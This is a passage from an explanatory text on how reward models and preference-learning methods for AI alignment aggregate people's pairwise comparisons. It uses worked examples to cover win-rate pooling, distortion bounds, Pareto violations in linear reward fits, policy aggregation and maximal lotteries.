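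When a reward model fits the comparisons as closely as possible, each answer's predicted win rate against the alternatives equals its actual win rate. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate. Pooling overall comparisons is therefore person-first, but it averages people's chances of choosing an answer instead of their rewards.

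Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of people, here represented by Ann and Ben:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's reward | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Ben's reward | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Win rate with only answers 1 and 2 | 49.8% | 50.2% | |
| Win rate with all three | 68% | 57% | 25% |

Answer 2 has the highest average reward, but adding answer 3 to the comparisons makes answer 1 rank first, even though nobody likes answer 3 best. Ann usually prefers answer 3 to answer 2, which lowers answer 2's win rate. Ben prefers answer 2 to answer 3 by a gap of 7, but this can't offset Ann's effect, because a gap of 3 would already make him choose answer 2 about 95% of the time.

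The fitted ranking depends on which answers the developer happened to compare, and more data won't fix this. Shirali and colleagues tested how common the problem is on 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, using rewards estimated for political groups. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the ranking for 20% of the questions and the top option for about 9%. Adding near-copies of an answer can also change the ranking. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbors, but it requires someone to decide which answers count as close.

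Some developers first reduce the votes on each pair to the majority's choice. The fitted model then ranks answers by how many others they beat, which is called the Copeland rule. In the example, this ranks answer 2 first again, but only because its 50.2% majority over answer 1 counts as a full win.

A separate reward model for each value has the same problem within each column. On each value, the divisive answer from the previous section had rewards of 4.5 and −4 relative to the steady one. Comparisons between just these two answers would give the divisive one a pooled reward of about 0.01, rather than its average reward of 0.25.

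Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can recover the average reward from pooled comparisons if the comparisons are anonymous. If we multiply the rewards of everyone in a group by 1,000, then add indifferent people until the original members are one in a thousand, every answer's average reward stays the same, but nearly all the choices become coin flips. Any ranking of the answers could produce such choices, so no method can reliably find the right ranking from a fixed number of comparisons.

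Comparisons are more informative when we know who made them. Suppose Ann and Ben both compare answers 1 and 2, and Ann prefers answer 1 by 5 units of reward while Ben prefers answer 2 by 6. The odds that both pick answer 2 rather than both picking answer 1 are e⁻⁵ × e⁶ = e, or about 2.7 to 1. The exponents add up to 1, which is answer 2's lead in total reward. We can therefore estimate the average reward difference from the cases where they agree, but they agree on less than 1% of such comparisons. For more than three types of people, Shirali and colleagues prove that any consistent method of training the AI directly on such data must discard every case of disagreement. They suggest learning a reward model for each type and averaging the results. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per person can be enough to identify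 the mix of types in a population.

### How much welfare can comparisons lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much this missing information can reduce average utility. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose by a Bradley-Terry model in which a number β multiplies the differences in utility between options. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves, so a distortion of 1 is perfect.

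Suppose β is 5. A fifth of the population gets a utility of 1 from one special answer and 0 from all the others. Everyone else gets 0 from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the others. The special answer then wins about half of its comparisons, and a tiny adjustment to the numbers makes it exactly half. All the answers then look equally good in the comparisons, but the special one has an average utility of 0.2 and the others have 0.08. With many answers to choose from, any method that relies on these comparisons will probably miss the special one and choose an answer whose average utility is about 2.5 times lower.

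With one comparison per person and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

The bound is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.53 for β = 5 and 5.0 for β = 10. It gets worse as people choose more consistently, because their occasional lapses show how much they care.

Without a limit on how far training can change the AI, standard reward learning has a distortion of at least about β for large β, and at most a multiple of β². With a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in β. The fitted rewards are least accurate for pairs that annotators rarely compared, and the limit can force the AI to choose between the answers in those pairs.

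These are worst cases, not estimates of typical losses. They also depend on the assumption that a given utility between 0 and 1 means the same for everyone. Distortion therefore measures the loss from not observing comparable utilities, but it is not evidence that such utilities exist.

A developer who knows something about each user can do better than a single policy for everyone. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a method that achieves the best possible distortion bound for many overlapping groups at once. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the method was trained on one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that ignored groups.

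### Unanimous preferences that the fit reverses

If a reward model fits a separate reward for every answer, its ranking satisfies the Pareto principle, because an answer that everyone prefers to another also has a higher Borda score. But real reward models have to score new answers, so they compute rewards from an answer's features. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, which they call linear social choice. Everyone agrees on each answer's features, but each person has their own weights, and their reward for an answer is the weighted sum of its features. In practice, the features would usually come from a language model's internal representations and might not match any named value.

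If a developer knew the weights, this would be an easy case, because people agree on the scores and the order of aggregation doesn't matter. But Ge and colleagues prove that fitting a linear reward to comparisons can violate the Pareto principle, even with everyone's complete ranking. Their result covers the Bradley-Terry model and many other standard ways of fitting. Their proof uses six answers, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) reduces this to four.

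Here is a case with four answers. Ann and Cal care only about helpfulness in this example, and Ben only about caution:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Caution | Total with average weights | Fitted reward, relative to E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 21 | 90 | 44 | −0.04 |
| E | 20 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| F | 30 | 20 | 26.7 | 0.35 |
| G | 90 | 10 | 63.3 | 0.83 |

Everyone prefers D to E, since D is both more helpful and more cautious. But the linear Bradley-Terry model that best fits all their comparisons ranks E above D. It gives each point of helpfulness a weight of 0.0074 and each point of caution a weight of −0.0046, even though nobody dislikes caution.

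Answer F causes much of the problem. It beats D and E by two votes to one, although it is only a little more helpful and much less cautious. Ann and Cal chose it for its helpfulness, but their choices don't record the reason, so the fit attributes some of F's success to its lack of caution. That effect outweighs the one comparison between D and E.

Hollender and Kraiczy apply the same mathematics to values by treating each principle as a voter. In the example, helpfulness would have two thirds of the votes and caution one third. The failure is just as troubling here, because D gets a lower reward than E despite being better on both values. Hollender and Kraiczy show that more flexible reward models can fail too, including polynomials of any fixed degree and some small neural networks. The Pareto principle holds again for linear rewards if the comparisons cover all directions in the space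 of features evenly and the answers in each pair are equally far apart. The example is far from meeting these conditions, since five of its six comparisons set more helpfulness against more caution.

Ge and colleagues propose a different solution, based on the Copeland rule. It ranks answers from the top down. For each place, it considers the answers that a linear reward could put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one that beats the most others in majority votes. If a linear reward can match the majority on every pair, the rule does so too. The rule needs data on which preferences are unanimous, because Ge and colleagues prove that no linear rule can satisfy the Pareto principle if it uses only the winner of each majority vote.

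That solution assumes that each person's ranking fits a linear reward. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop this assumption. They allow a separate correction to each answer's reward and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies all unanimous preferences and as many majority preferences as possible without creating a cycle. For example, if three answers score 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature, a linear reward can't rank the middle one first without a correction.

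Corrections for known answers don't help to score new ones, so Nasipuri and colleagues also penalize the mistakes that the linear part makes on its own. They tested this with data from the Habermas Machine, a project in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements. Here are the shares of preferences that the linear part reversed:

| Method | Unanimous preferences | Other majority preferences | All |
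|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley-Terry fit | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Fit with corrections and penalties | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

Ordinary fitting reverses a few unanimous preferences in real data. The improvement is large, but it was measured on the same preferences the method was fitted to, so the results don't show how well the method would score new statements.

Following majorities can lower total utility. In the example with four answers, Ann and Cal form a majority on every disputed pair, so both solutions rank the answers G, F, D, E, and Ben's disagreements have no effect. With average weights, the group would put F last, because F gives Ann and Cal only 9 or 10 points more than D and E do and gives Ben at least 60 fewer. For a developer who wants to maximize total utility, a departure from the majority isn't always a mistake.

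### Ranking whole policies

A group can also avoid comparing reward scales by using each person's ranking of the AI's possible policies. A policy specifies how likely the AI is to take each action in each situation. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) address the familiar problem that a sum of rewards depends on the units chosen for each person. They represent the possible policies as points in a geometric shape and score a policy, for each person, by the share of the shape's volume occupied by policies that person likes less.

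Ann gave answers A, B and C overall scores of 9, 6 and 1. If the AI can mix these answers in any proportions, always giving B is better for her than 5/8 of all mixtures. This share stays the same if we double her scores or add 10 to each. It also equals the chance of A in the earlier lottery between A and C that tested her utilities. The method therefore keeps some information about how strongly she prefers each answer, but measures it relative to her own best and worst options.

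Once everyone has such scores, the group can add them up, which works like a Borda count over policies. It can also look for a policy that ranks high for everyone. Alamdari and colleagues found this approach, called quantile fairness, especially appealing in their experiments. A rule can protect the worst-off person here because the scores no longer contain the unknown constants.

This method is person-first, since it needs each person's overall reward before it can measure any volumes. It loses information about stakes, just as rescaling everyone's ratings to the range 0 to 1 does. Like the Borda count, it is sensitive to copies. If the AI gets a second answer just as bad as C, Ann's score for B rises from 0.63 to 0.86, although nothing about B has changed. Some of the voting rules are hard to compute, so Alamdari and colleagues use integer programming for them.

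### Choosing at random

A maximal lottery is a random mix of answers that no other mix can beat. If we draw one answer from it and one from any other mix, annotators prefer the first at least half the time on average. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer U to V, 60% prefer V to W, and 70% prefer W to U. The majority preferences form a cycle, so each answer loses to another. The maximal lottery picks U a quarter of the time, V half the time and W a quarter of the time. Against any single answer, it wins as often as it loses on average.

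Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to language models. It trains an AI to produce answers that people prefer to those of any competing policy, usually by having it compete against versions of itself. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion equals the lower bound given above, so no method has a better guarantee when each person makes one comparison. This also holds when training limits how far the AI can move from its original behavior.

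Maximal lotteries don't need a reward scale, but they ignore how strongly people feel, and users may get different answers to the same question. Exact copies of an answer don't affect the result, though Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can. The randomness also doesn't ensure the fair chances that Diamond wanted. If one answer beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks it, so Ann, Cal and Ben would always get G.

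When annotators make overall comparisons, a maximal lottery is person-first, because each annotator combines the values before choosing. A developer could instead pool annotators' marks on separate criteria, and the order would matter as much as before. For the five annotators in the Ostrogorski paradox, a maximal lottery would always pick X if it used their overall choices and Y if it used their pooled marks.
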